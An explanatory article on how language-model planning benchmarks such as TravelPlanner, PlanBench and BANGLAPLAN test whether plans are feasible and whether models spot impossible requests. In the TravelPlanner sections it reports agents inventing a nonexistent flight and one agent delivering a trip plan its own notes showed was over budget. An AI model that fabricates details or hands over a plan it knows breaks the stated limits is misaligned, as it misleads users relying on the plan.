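# Infeasible plans presented as workable in language model planning benchmarks

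## What makes a plan feasible and how a benchmark checks it

People ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for itineraries, timetables and lists of steps. The reply often looks finished because it includes days, times and prices, but a reader who doesn't check the details can't tell whether the plan overspends the budget or reaches a museum after closing time. Some requests are impossible because no plan can meet all the limits, and a model may answer those with a tidy itinerary too. A planning benchmark is a set of planning requests and a method for scoring the replies. It can measure whether a model builds plans that work and whether it recognises when no such plan exists. A model may be able to do only one of these.

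### One morning, two closing times

*BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026), a benchmark of everyday planning requests written in Bangla, uses a pair of problems about a student who has to print her admit card on the morning of an exam. The print shop opens at 8:00, printing takes 10 minutes, and the journey to the exam centre takes 25, so she can arrive at 8:35 at the earliest. If the gate closes at 8:45, she has ten minutes to spare, but if it closes at 8:30, no plan works.

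The closing time is a hard constraint, which is a requirement that a plan must meet to be acceptable. The shop's opening hour and the rule that printing comes before travel are also hard constraints. A wish for a window seat would only be a preference. A valid plan, also called a feasible plan, meets every hard constraint and reaches the goal. A problem is solvable if at least one valid plan exists, and unsolvable, or infeasible, if none does.

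If the gate closes at 8:45, the student can start printing any time from 8:00 to 8:10 and still get in, provided she leaves as soon as the printing is done. A plan that starts the printing at 8:15 is invalid, although the problem is solvable. If the gate closes at 8:30, every plan is invalid, even one that looks sensible.

### States and actions, variables and limits

Researchers formalize such problems in two ways. One is classical planning, which describes a world whose state changes as someone acts on it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) defines a planning task by its states, its actions, an initial state, a set of goal states and a transition function, which gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state. The function is partial, and if it has no value for a state and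 an action, the action is not applicable in that state. A plan is executable if each action is applicable in the state produced by the actions before it, and valid if it also ends in a goal state.

Benchmarks of this type usually use PDDL, a formal language in which each action has preconditions (what must hold before it) and effects (what it changes). In the simplest version, a state is the set of facts that are true. An action is applicable if all its preconditions are in that set, and its effects delete some facts and add others. The student's problem also needs a clock. "Print" requires her to be at the shop at 8:00 or later; it gives her the card and advances the clock by 10 minutes. "Travel" advances it by 25. "Enter" requires her to be at the gate with the card, no later than closing time. If the gate closes at 8:30, she can print and travel but not enter, because she arrives at 8:35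 at the earliest. The plan has a precondition violation, meaning a step that cannot be carried out in the state the earlier steps produce.

Travel and scheduling problems are often more naturally expressed as constraint satisfaction problems. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system of cooperating language model agents for trip planning, treats an itinerary this way. The problem has variables (lunch on day 1, the hotel on day 2), a domain of allowed values for each variable (for lunch, the restaurants open in that city), and constraints on which values may occur together. A complete assignment gives every variable a value, and it is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints.

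The student has two variables here, the time *p* at which printing starts and the time *d* at which she departs. With *g* for the closing time, the constraints are:

- *p* ≥ 8:00
- *d* ≥ *p* + 10 minutes
- *d* + 25 minutes ≤ *g*

The first two constraints force *d* + 25 minutes to be 8:35 or later, so a solution exists exactly when *g* is 8:35 or later. This proves that no plan works for the 8:30 gate.

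Trip planning has two complications that the exam gate example lacks. First, some constraints are unstated. Choi and colleagues separate explicit constraints, such as a budget, from implicit ones, such as ending a holiday in the city where it began. Each benchmark has to specify which implicit constraints count, and benchmarks may differ. Second, the domains can be incomplete. When an agent has to search for hotels, a problem may have no solution among the hotels found so far but become solvable after another search. "Unsolvable" therefore means unsolvable given certain options, so the label is most reliable when the benchmark fixes the options in advance.

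### The possible outcomes

A model's reply to a planning problem falls into one of a few cells.

| Model's output | Solvable problem | Unsolvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | Success | Cannot occur |
| Invalid plan | Failed plan: a broken constraint or a missed goal | False plan (a missed infeasibility) |
| "No solution" | False abstention | Detection |
| Unusable output | Format error | Missed infeasibility, but no false plan |

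Missed infeasibility is any response to an unsolvable problem that doesn't declare it unsolvable. A false plan is a narrower case, where the model proposes a plan anyway. The distinction matters for weak models, which sometimes return text that no program can parse. Such a reply counts as missed infeasibility but not as a false plan, because it doesn't offer the user an impossible itinerary.

The answer contract, the benchmark's instructions on what the model may return, determines which cells a model can reach. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ask for either a block with one action per line or the single word UNSOLVABLE, so a program can sort the replies. If the contract mentions only plans, the "no solution" row stays nearly empty, and a missed infeasibility is weaker evidence about the model. Free-text replies are harder to sort, so *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of unanswerable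 questions, uses a second language model to decide whether a reply declines to answer.

The invalid-plan row needs care where a benchmark accepts only one answer per problem. *BANGLAPLAN* states enough objectives and tie-breaking rules to leave a single best plan, and it marks every other plan wrong, including plans that would work. Masud and colleagues checked whether the plans marked wrong were infeasible. Of 50 sampled from Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, 49 broke a hard constraint. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model in the test, produced only six wrong plans on solvable problems, and four of those met every hard constraint. As models improve, a plan marked wrong on this type of test becomes less likely to be infeasible.

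### Detection has to be read beside false abstention

The detection rate is the share of unsolvable problems that the model correctly declares unsolvable. This rate alone doesn't show whether a model can tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones, because a program that answers "infeasible" to every problem scores 100% while rejecting every solvable one. Overall accuracy doesn't fully reveal this failure either, because the same program would score 25.6% on *BANGLAPLAN*, where 256 of the 1,000 problems are infeasible.

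A simple remedy is to subtract:

detection rate − false-abstention rate

where the second term is the share of solvable problems that the model declares unsolvable. The program that always says "infeasible" gets 100 − 100 = 0. A model that always proposes a plan gets 0 − 0 = 0. So, on average, does one that tosses a coin. Only a model that says "no solution" more often when it is true scores above zero, and a perfect one reaches 100 points. Statisticians know this quantity as Youden's J, and *I-CALM* (2026) applies it to factual questions for the same purpose, to tell targeted abstention from indiscriminate abstention.

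A comparison from Masud and colleagues shows why it is useful to subtract the false-abstention rate from the detection rate. They gave Qwen3.5-4B the same problems in Bangla and in English. Its detection rate doubled from 30.9% in Bangla to 62.5% in English, but its false-abstention rate also rose, from 16.5% to 48.3%. The difference between the two rates barely changed, from 14.4 points to 14.2, so the model answered "infeasible" more often in English without getting better at distinguishing infeasible problems from feasible ones.

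A low score can also result from opposite habits. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four older models that were not trained for long reasoning. The models detected unsolvability in 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks (8.9%) and wrongly abstained in one of 1,440 attempts at solvable ones. The difference of just under 9 points is lower than Qwen's, even though these models almost never rejected a solvable task. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which pairs tasks an agent should carry out with near-copies it should decline, likewise warns that very different models can get the same combined score on its benchmark. Published results should therefore include both rates as well as the difference.

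The difference also doesn't measure whether the plans work. A model could sort solvable from unsolvable problems perfectly and still get every plan wrong, so the share of valid plans is a separate measure. The detection rate is imprecise when the sample is small. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used ten unsolvable tasks per configuration, so one lucky guess raises the rate by ten percentage points.

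### Validators and language model judges

A validator is a program that checks a plan against the formal rules of the problem, without relying on a language model's judgement. VAL, a validator for PDDL plans, starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order, checking each one's preconditions before applying its effects. If every action succeeds, VAL checks whether the final state meets the goal. If an action fails, VAL reports which one and which preconditions were not met. Travel benchmarks use simpler checks. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) runs nine, including that there is a hotel for every night, that visits fall within opening hours, and that no person has overlapping activities. A plan that fails any check is invalid.

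The alternative is to have another language model judge the plan. This takes little effort and works on loose prose. *GroupTravelBench* uses a judge to assess the quality of the planning conversation, for which no formal rule exists. *TREK* (2026), another travel benchmark, rejects judges entirely for checking validity, arguing that they are biased and unstable and cannot certify that a plan can be executed.

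How often a judge errs depends heavily on the model and the information it is given. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 720 samples. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the humans 92.22% of the time with a reference answer and 80.83% without one. On a narrower task, *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could sort plans from PlanBench, a classical planning benchmark, into valid and invalid. GPT-4o classified 80.37% of them correctly. Most of its errors were rejections of valid plans, of which it accepted only 68%. GPT-5 classified 99.59% correctly.

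That last figure weakens the long-standing criticism that language models cannot check plans, at least for short plans with clearly stated rules. But a judge is still not equivalent to a validator. Four wrong verdicts in a thousand matter when GPT-6.1 Sol misses only 13 of *BANGLAPLAN*'s 1,000 problems, and nothing in a judge's verdict shows whether it is wrong.

Validators can also go wrong in the translation into formal rules. Ramani and colleagues also had the two models rewrite each plan as a formal model for a verification program to check. Accuracy fell to 95.89% for GPT-5 and 52.06% for GPT-4o, excluding the cases with no usable translation (6.87% for GPT-5 and 34.61% for GPT-4o). *TripScore* (2025) describes a generated rule for "overnight on train" that required a departure after 23:00 or an arrival before 6:00. A train that leaves at 20:00 and arrives at 8:00 the next day fails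 this rule, so the checker rejects a valid plan.

Benchmark designers can avoid much of the parsing by writing tasks in a formal language first. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote their tasks in PDDL, had GPT-5 turn them into prose, and compared the prose with the source by hand, so only the model's answer needs parsing. That parsing can still go wrong. *LexiCon* (2025) matches a badly written step to the formal action with the most similar spelling, which could occasionally credit a model with a different action from the one in its answer. Such errors can be measured. For *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026), two of its authors checked 100 itineraries by hand and found their automatic checker exactly right on 95.

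### Proving that no plan exists

A claim that no plan exists is usually much harder to check than a plan. Checking a forty-step plan means checking each step and then the goal, but a claim of "no solution" covers every possible sequence of actions. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018), in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, point out that the state space is exponentially larger than the task description. Thirty true-or-false facts already allow about a billion states, and a proof must show that no path through them leads from the start to a goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains that deciding whether a classical plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification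 of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, add that a written proof of unsolvability can be exponentially long in the worst case.

Many unsolvable problems have short proofs that no plan exists. Eriksson and colleagues construct such proofs by finding a set of states that includes the start, includes no goal, and cannot be left by any action. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a box against an outer wall can never leave that wall, so the puzzle is unsolvable if the box's target is elsewhere. However, a planner that they equipped to write these proofs found 212 test problems unsolvable but produced proofs for only 136, of which an independent checker confirmed 123 within the time and memory limits.

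Benchmark designers mostly avoid the difficulty by taking a solvable problem and breaking it, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city or by asking for 187 units when 186 are available. They then know the right answer in advance, and a model is credited with detecting infeasibility if its answer matches that label. The model does not have to prove that the problem is infeasible, so a correct guess gets the same credit as a sound argument.

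The worst-case theory is therefore also a poor guide to how hard a benchmark's unsolvable items are for a model. Many of them are unsolvable because of a single conflict, as in the 8:30 gate example. A model that finds the conflict needs only one line of arithmetic to show that no plan works, whereas on the solvable twin it has to get every step of the plan right.

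## Travel plans that are delivered but break the budget or other limits

A trip is a good test of whether a plan that looks finished works, because each booking uses money and time that the other bookings need. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that much of the later work on travel planning builds on. An agent, meaning a language model that can call tools repeatedly, receives a request such as three days in Tucson for one person on $1,400. It looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary, which a program then checks.

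### How TravelPlanner works

The benchmark splits 1,225 requests into 45 for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Trips last three, five or seven days and cover one, two or three cities. Easy requests are for one traveller with a budget. Medium ones are for two to eight people and add one more limit, such as a cuisine or a house rule about pets. Hard ones have three limits from a pool that also includes bans on flying or driving.

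Six search tools give access to fixed databases of about 3.8 million flights, 17,603 driving distances, 9,552 restaurants, 5,303 attractions, 5,064 places to stay and 312 cities. A seventh tool is a notebook, and the planning step receives only what the agent has saved there. The data are partly artificial, because Xie and colleagues set flight prices by multiplying the distance by a random factor and assigned Airbnb listings to cities at random. In one reference plan for Colorado, the travellers therefore stay at "Lovely 1 BD on the Upper West Side" in Grand Junction. An agent has to look things up because it can't rely on memorized facts about American cities.

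The scoring script applies up to 13 constraints.

| Constraint | What the plan must do |
|---|---|
| **Commonsense** | |
| Within sandbox | Use only flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions that exist in the databases |
| Complete information | Leave out nothing essential, such as a night's lodging |
| Within current city | Keep each day's activities in that day's city |
| Reasonable city route | Move between cities in a sensible order |
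| Diverse restaurants | Never repeat a restaurant |
| Diverse attractions | Never repeat an attraction |
| Non-conflicting transport | Avoid combinations such as driving one's own car and flying |
| Minimum nights | Stay as long as the lodging requires |
| **Stated in the request** | |
| Budget | Keep the total cost within the limit |
| Room rule | Choose lodging that allows, for example, pets or young children |
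| Room type | Book the kind of room requested |
| Cuisine | Include the cuisines requested |
| Transport | Avoid flights or driving if the request rules them out |

Xie and colleagues call only the last five "hard constraints", but a plan that breaks any of the eight commonsense rules also fails. For an easy request, whose only hard constraint is a budget, nine of the 13 rules apply.

The delivery rate is the share of requests for which the agent hands over a complete plan within 30 steps, whether or not the plan is valid. The final pass rate is the share for which the plan meets every constraint. Xie and colleagues also report two intermediate measures, separately for the commonsense and the stated constraints. With *P* for the set of plans and *C*ₚ for the constraints that apply to plan *p*, they are:

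- micro pass rate = (constraints passed, summed over all plans in *P*) ÷ (sum of |*C*ₚ| over all plans in *P*)
- macro pass rate = (number of plans that pass everything in their *C*ₚ) ÷ |*P*|

If ten plans each break one of the eight commonsense rules, the micro rate (the share of checks passed) is 70/80, or 87.5%, and the macro rate (the share of plans that pass every check) is zero. Xie and colleagues got a similar result from a simple baseline program that always picks the cheapest transport, restaurant and room. It passed 72.0% of the commonsense checks on the test set, but none of its plans passed all eight, probably because it chose the cheapest restaurant for every meal.

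### The first results

Xie and colleagues tested the models in two settings. In the two-stage setting, the agent had to find the information before planning. In the sole-planning setting, the model received the destination cities and all the relevant data in its prompt. The table gives the results on the 1,000 test requests, in per cent. ReAct is a method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, and Reflexion adds written reflection on earlier failed attempts.

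| Setting and model | Delivery rate | All commonsense rules met | All stated limits met | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest-option program | 100 | 0 | 31.8 | 0 |
| **Two-stage** | | | | |
| Mistral-7B | 7.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 51.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro | 39.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 91.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 93.1 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| **Sole-planning** | | | | |
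| GPT-3.5-Turbo, direct | 100 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, told to think step by step | 100 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, ReAct | 81.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Reflexion | 92.1 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, direct | 99.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemini Pro, direct | 93.7 | 7.9 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, direct | 100 | 15.2 | 23.1 | 4.4 |

Six of the 931 travel plans that the GPT-4-Turbo agent delivered were valid, and none of the 918 from GPT-3.5-Turbo were.

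A high delivery rate doesn't necessarily indicate good behaviour. Gemini Pro's low rate in the two-stage setting partly reflects restraint, because the model tended to refuse to write a plan when it had not collected enough information. Such a refusal lowers the delivery rate as much as repeating the same failed search until the steps run out.

Many of the problems in the two-stage setting began with the search. For seven-day trips, the GPT-4-Turbo agent saved an average of 0.8 flight searches in its notebook, while the reference plans needed 4.0. Some agents searched for flights in 2023, although all the flight data are from 2022, and repeated the wrong year after getting no results. One of them, planning a trip from Syracuse to Georgia, stopped searching and invented a flight, F1234567. About a third of the GPT-4-Turbo agent's plans passed the within-sandbox rule.

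Supplying the data raised that share to between 71% and 79%, depending on difficulty, but the final pass rate reached only 4.4%. Models still mixed up details, such as using one flight number for both the outward and return journeys. They did worst on the budget and the minimum stay, which GPT-4-Turbo met in roughly a quarter to just over a third of its plans. Xie and colleagues point out that these two constraints require looking ahead. Booking a hotel with a three-night minimum on day one is a mistake if the traveller leaves on day three, and a model can't tell from any single purchase that the total will be too high. A model that writes its plan from beginning to end has to foresee such problems or go back and fix them.

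One agent delivered a travel plan after finding that it was over budget. The agent had $3,000 for three days in San Diego, and a cost tool calculated daily costs of $1,412, $721 and $1,114, for a total of $3,247. The agent swapped in a cheaper lunch and then a cheaper breakfast, reducing the total to $3,216. It didn't change the flights or the hotel, reasoned that a small overrun might be acceptable, and finished. Delivering such a plan may or may not amount to claiming that it works, but the agent's notes recorded that this one broke the limit.

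### Why passing most constraints is not enough

The final pass rate is lower than the micro rates partly because a plan must meet every constraint to pass. Suppose a plan faces 13 constraints and the model meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would then meet all 13 with probability 0.95^13, or about 51%. At 90% per constraint, that falls to 0.90^13, or about 25%. To produce valid plans nine times in ten, the model would need to meet each constraint about 99.2% of the time.

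Multiplying the pass rates for each rule treats failures as independent, which is a simplification. One invented hotel can break several rules at once, which concentrates the failures in fewer plans and leaves more plans with none. Meeting one constraint can also lead a model to break another, as when it saves money by sending the travellers back to the same cheap restaurant. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a planning system tested later on the same benchmark, whose larger version met the eight commonsense rules 95.1% of the time on average. Multiplying its eight separate rates gives 66%, but 73.6% of its validation plans passed all eight. The failures were concentrated in fewer plans than independence would predict, though more than a quarter of the plans still broke at least one rule.

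A single budgeting mistake can spoil an otherwise sound plan. In an invented request, three travellers have $1,400 for a three-day trip. Each of the two flights costs $180 per person, a two-person room costs $150 a night for two nights, and meals cost $35 per person per day.

| Item | Counted for one traveller | Counted for three |
|---|---|---|
| Flights, two legs | $360 | $1,080 |
| Lodging, two nights | $300 | $600 (two rooms) |
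| Meals, three days | $105 | $315 |
| **Total** | **$765** | **$1,995** |

A model that adds up the prices as listed gets $765 and concludes that the travellers have $635 to spare, when they are actually $595 short. Multiplying $765 by three gives $2,295, which is also wrong because it includes a third room that the group doesn't need. Such an itinerary can have real flights and hotels and a sensible plan for each day, so the error can be found only by redoing the sum. TravelPlanner's script does this using the database prices and the size of the group.

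### Newer models on harder trips

The models in the 2024 test are long out of date. The benchmark *DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026) tested much stronger ones on 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English. The agent must produce a schedule accurate to the minute, with itemised costs, and may make up to 400 tool calls. Some obstacles appear only during the search, such as an attraction that is closed on the planned day or a flight with too few seats left.

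A program scores each plan on eight commonsense dimensions, made up of 21 checks, and on the personal requirements in the request. The composite score averages the two parts and gives partial credit for the commonsense dimensions. Case accuracy, the counterpart of the final pass rate, counts only plans with no errors. The table shows both measures for six configurations, as percentages averaged over four runs.

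| Model | Composite score | Fully correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 85.8 | 35.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, with thinking | 75.1 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 72.3 | 18.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, without thinking | 63.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 42.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 41.8 | 0.7 |

GPT-5.2 had the best result of all the models tested, but about two in three of its plans contained at least one error. The error rate is this high mostly because a plan must pass every check to be fully correct. The model averaged 88.5% across the eight commonsense dimensions and met all the personal requirements in 83.3% of tasks. If these successes were independent, at most 31% of its plans would be fully correct, close to the 35.0% observed.

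Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.4% to 35.0%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that agents still lacked reliable ways to check a whole plan for consistency and backtrack when something didn't fit, and that they missed obstacles hidden in the data more often than requirements stated in the request.

Comparing the 35.0% with TravelPlanner's 0.6% doesn't measure progress, because the tasks differ and the newer ones demand more detail. The 35.0% also dates from early 2026. GPT-5.2 is older than GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that did so well on *BANGLAPLAN*, and a current model may score higher.

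Agents also deliver unreliable plans when they have to gather facts from the web instead of a structured database. In *VeriTrip*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) had agents search 8,210 web documents, some outdated or contradictory, and compared each detail of the itinerary with a hidden set of verified facts. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, delivered plans at high rates but failed on factual reliability and detailed preferences. Xu and colleagues contrast this set-up with *ChinaTravel* and *TripScore*, two benchmarks that use requests from real users but supply the facts through structured tools.

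### Systems with added checkers

The highest TravelPlanner scores come from systems that add other components to a language model. In HiMAP-Travel, a coordinator first assigns a city and a rough budget to each day. Separate planners then work on the days in parallel, sharing one ledger that records the money spent, the places already booked and the mode of transport. The ledger rejects any choice that would exceed the budget or repeat a restaurant, and the planner has to try again.

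The system reached a final pass rate of 52.65% on the test set with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Bui and colleagues trained for the task. Removing the ledger cut the validation score from 52.78% to 43.2%. A system that plans one day at a time, built on the same model with the same kind of training, scored 43.98% on the test set. ATLAS, the multi-agent system by Choi and colleagues, had reached 35.00% with the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training and checking can apparently make up for much of a model's smaller size, so none of these scores measures what a model can do without such help.

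Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, tested an approach that needs no training. GPT-4o writes a plan, a rule-based evaluator scores it, and the model revises the weak parts for up to five rounds. When revisions targeted only the budget, the final pass rate rose from 25% to 35%, but the share of commonsense checks passed fell from 88.9% to 81.1%, so the repairs seem to have caused new errors. When revisions covered all constraints, the final pass rate rose from 20% to 45%. The two experiments give different scores for what is described as the same unrevised baseline, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

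The delivery rate was 100% before and after revision in both experiments, so an operator who monitored only whether users received a complete itinerary would have seen no change. The evaluator's deductions for going over budget increased in steps, and it gave zero only when the overrun exceeded 30%, so a plan slightly over budget could still meet the evaluator's threshold.

HiMAP-Travel's remaining failures show what a ledger leaves unsolved. Bui and colleagues examined 200 failed test plans by hand:

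| Main fault | Plans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Over budget | 68 | 34.0% |
| Repeated restaurant or attraction | 47 | 23.5% |
| Impossible route | 29 | 14.5% |
| Required city missing | 23 | 11.5% |
| Stay shorter than the lodging's minimum | 21 | 10.5% |
| Conflict between constraints | 12 | 6.0% |

Of the 68 budget failures, 42 came from overspending in the first two days, which left too little for the rest of the trip. The other 26 came from small errors that accumulated. The days of departure and return typically take 40% to 50% of the budget, so splitting the money evenly over the days would not solve the problem.

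Bui and colleagues believe that planners which work through a trip in order take less account of the budget as search results pile up. On five-day trips, their day-by-day baseline was within budget 98% of the time on day 1, 76% on day 3 and 42% on day 5, while HiMAP-Travel was still within budget 91% of the time on day 5. The explanation is plausible, but the decline alone doesn't establish it. Total spending can only rise during a trip, so a planner that spends a little too much every day would show a similar pattern even if it took as much account of the budget on day 5 as on day 1.

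The paper gives the number of failed test plans as both 473 and 637, but only 473 fits the reported pass rate. It also puts HiMAP-Travel's overall rate of budget violations at 4.1%, although 34.0% of 473 failures would be about 16% of all test plans. The hand-checked sample is probably the better guide to which faults are common.

### The dispute over the scoring rules

Some of the failures TravelPlanner records may be due to its rules. In *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents*, Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024) object that a tourist may reasonably return to a favourite restaurant, which breaks the diverse-restaurants rule, or eat at the airport, which breaks the within-sandbox rule. Models were also not always told about the diverse-restaurants rule. Xie and colleagues mentioned in their prompt for ReAct and Reflexion that meals and attractions should be diverse,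 but in their direct-planning prompt they asked only for details that agree with common sense.

Zhang, Goh and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the same planners with and without a hint that explained the unusual rules. Their own system, PMC, divides a trip into subtasks and gives them to several cooperating agents. The table shows final pass rates (%) on the 308 three-day test requests.

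| Planner | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as a ReAct agent | 0.65 | 2.92 |
| GPT-4 with all information supplied | 12.66 | 14.94 |
| GPT-4 with PMC | 22.40 | 42.68 |

The objection has some merit, since the hint nearly doubled PMC's score. A planner that already gets most things right has the most to gain from learning the last few rules. The unstated rules were a minor problem for the ordinary agent, which failed 97% of the requests even with the hint. It kept to the budget in only 10% to 14% of requests, depending on difficulty, although every request states its budget. Similarly, in the original results, the GPT-4-Turbo agent followed the disputed restaurant rule in more than 80% of cases but kept to the budget in about 10% at best.

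Knowledge of the rules also affects comparisons between systems. The instructions to HiMAP-Travel's day planners include the scorer's requirements, with a warning that mixing types of transport fails the evaluation. Bui and colleagues claim a lead of ten points over PMC's 42.68%, which they list under the name MTP. The size of that lead means little, because PMC's score covers only three-day trips, while HiMAP-Travel's covers trips of all three lengths.

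Later benchmarks tie their checks more closely to the request. *DEEPPLANNING* automatically turns a task's personal requirements into checking code, so the model can see in the request what the code will test. A language model still has to convert the written itinerary into a structured form before the code can check it, and the commonsense dimensions still include activity diversity.

The budget check that Xu and colleagues give as an example for *VeriTrip* is too loose, unlike *TripScore*'s overnight-train rule, which was too strict. It accepts any total up to 1.5 times the stated limit, so the three travellers' $1,995 trip would count as within their $1,400 budget.

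### Every request has a solution

TravelPlanner can't show whether a model recognises an impossible request, because Xie and colleagues designed all 1,225 requests to be solvable. Twenty graduate students wrote the reference plans, spending about 12 minutes on each, and every plan had to pass the scoring script. Xie and colleagues then reset each budget based on the reference plan's cost, because the original budgets might have been too generous. The requests are therefore demanding, but each has at least one known answer.

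A benchmark with only solvable tasks cannot measure how often a model detects that no plan exists, and a model that answered "no solution" would always be wrong. The instructions for ReAct and Reflexion require the agent to submit a final, complete plan and give it no way to report that none exists. *DEEPPLANNING* and *VeriTrip* also include only solvable tasks, so measuring detection requires benchmarks with impossible requests, such as *TREK*.

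An agent can run into a dead end on a solvable request by making a bad choice early on. In HiMAP-Travel, a day planner that can't complete its day reports it as infeasible, and the coordinator changes the trip. In one case, the planner could not find suitable lodging in Baltimore for eight people with young children and a $6,500 budget, so the coordinator moved the trip to Salisbury, where a valid plan existed.

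Bui and colleagues attribute the budget failures that remain after three such rounds to inherently infeasible requests. That conflicts with how Xie and colleagues built the benchmark, unless some reference plans are faulty. More likely, HiMAP-Travel never found a workable choice of cities and bookings. When all three rounds fail, it returns the highest-scoring attempt, which helps explain why it delivers a plan for every request but almost half of those plans are invalid.

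## Impossible steps and unreachable goals in classical planning tests

Faults are often easier to locate in a classical plan than in a travel plan, which can look sound day by day and still exceed its total budget. Each action in a classical plan has preconditions that either hold or don't at that point in the plan. Researchers can also make a solvable problem unsolvable by adding one condition to its goal, so the same rules can test whether a model builds valid plans and whether it recognises when none exists.

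### PlanBench and Blocksworld

In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) built a set of tests from the kinds of problems used at the International Planning Competition, where researchers compare planning programs. They objected that most claims about planning by language models rested on common-sense tasks, which a model may complete by recalling how people usually do them. Their prompts therefore state all the rules, and a validator checks the plans.

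PlanBench began with two domains, each a set of rules shared by many problems. In Logistics, trucks and aeroplanes carry packages. In Blocksworld, an arm that can hold one block at a time uses four actions to move a few blocks on a table. A block is "clear" if no other block is on top of it and the arm isn't holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear and on the table; the arm is empty | The arm holds X |
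| Put down X | The arm holds X | X is on the table and clear; the arm is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The arm holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is no longer clear; the arm is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the arm is empty | The arm holds X; Y is clear |

In the basic test, a prompt gives these rules in plain English, shows one solved problem and poses a new one. A program then tries to extract a plan from the reply, and if it can't, the reply counts as wrong. In one sample problem, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4's plan used six steps because it took both stacks apart before putting orange on red. Four steps would have been enough, since red could have stayed on blue, but the plan is valid, so the validator accepts it.

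The benchmark has eight types of test. In two, the model must produce a plan, either any valid one or an optimal one. In the others, it must check a plan, predict the result of carrying one out, recognise a reworded goal, reuse a plan, repair one after an unexpected change, or generalise from examples. None of the tests requires the model to decide whether a plan exists.

PlanBench also includes versions of both domains that replace the ordinary terms with misleading words or random strings. The disguised Blocksworld, called Mystery Blocksworld, has the same states, actions and shortest plans as the original. The renaming therefore doesn't affect a conventional planning program, but it removes the help a language model may get from training text about stacking blocks.

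### A tower that can be built and one that can't

Suppose block A is on block B, blocks B and C are on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. The plan "pick up B, stack B on C" fails at the first step because B must be clear before it can be picked up, and A is on top of it. A plan that works is to unstack A from B, put A on the table, pick up B, and stack B on C.

| Step | Why it is possible | Situation afterwards |
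|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack A from B | A is on B and clear; the arm is empty | The arm holds A; B is clear |
| 2. Put down A | The arm holds A | All three blocks are on the table and clear |
| 3. Pick up B | B is clear and on the table; the arm is empty | The arm holds B |
| 4. Stack B on C | The arm holds B; C is clear | B is on C |

Leaving out step 2 makes step 3 impossible because the arm is still holding A, even though B is clear. A model therefore has to keep track of the arm as well as the blocks. If a plan stops after step 2, both of its steps are possible, but it doesn't reach the goal.

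No plan can reach the goal of A on B, B on C and C on A. One of the three conditions would have to become true last. If it were C on A, the arm would be holding C just before that step, with B already on C. This is impossible because the arm can lift only a block with nothing on top, and it can't stack anything on a block it is holding. The same argument rules out the other two conditions. This is a small example of the proofs that Eriksson and colleagues construct, because no action leads from a state without a loop of blocks to a state with one.

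Any two of the three conditions are compatible, so a model that handles them one at a time can build the tower A on B on C and reach the conflict only at the third.

### GPT-4 and o1-preview in 2024

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested successive models on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps. The models included o1-preview, an early version of the first OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. The table shows how many of the 600 problems each model solved without a worked example in the prompt.

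| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

Models without long reasoning scored close to zero when the names were disguised. GPT-4 reached only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised names back into the ordinary ones. Valmeekam and colleagues took this as evidence that such models retrieve approximate matches from their training data instead of working out a plan.

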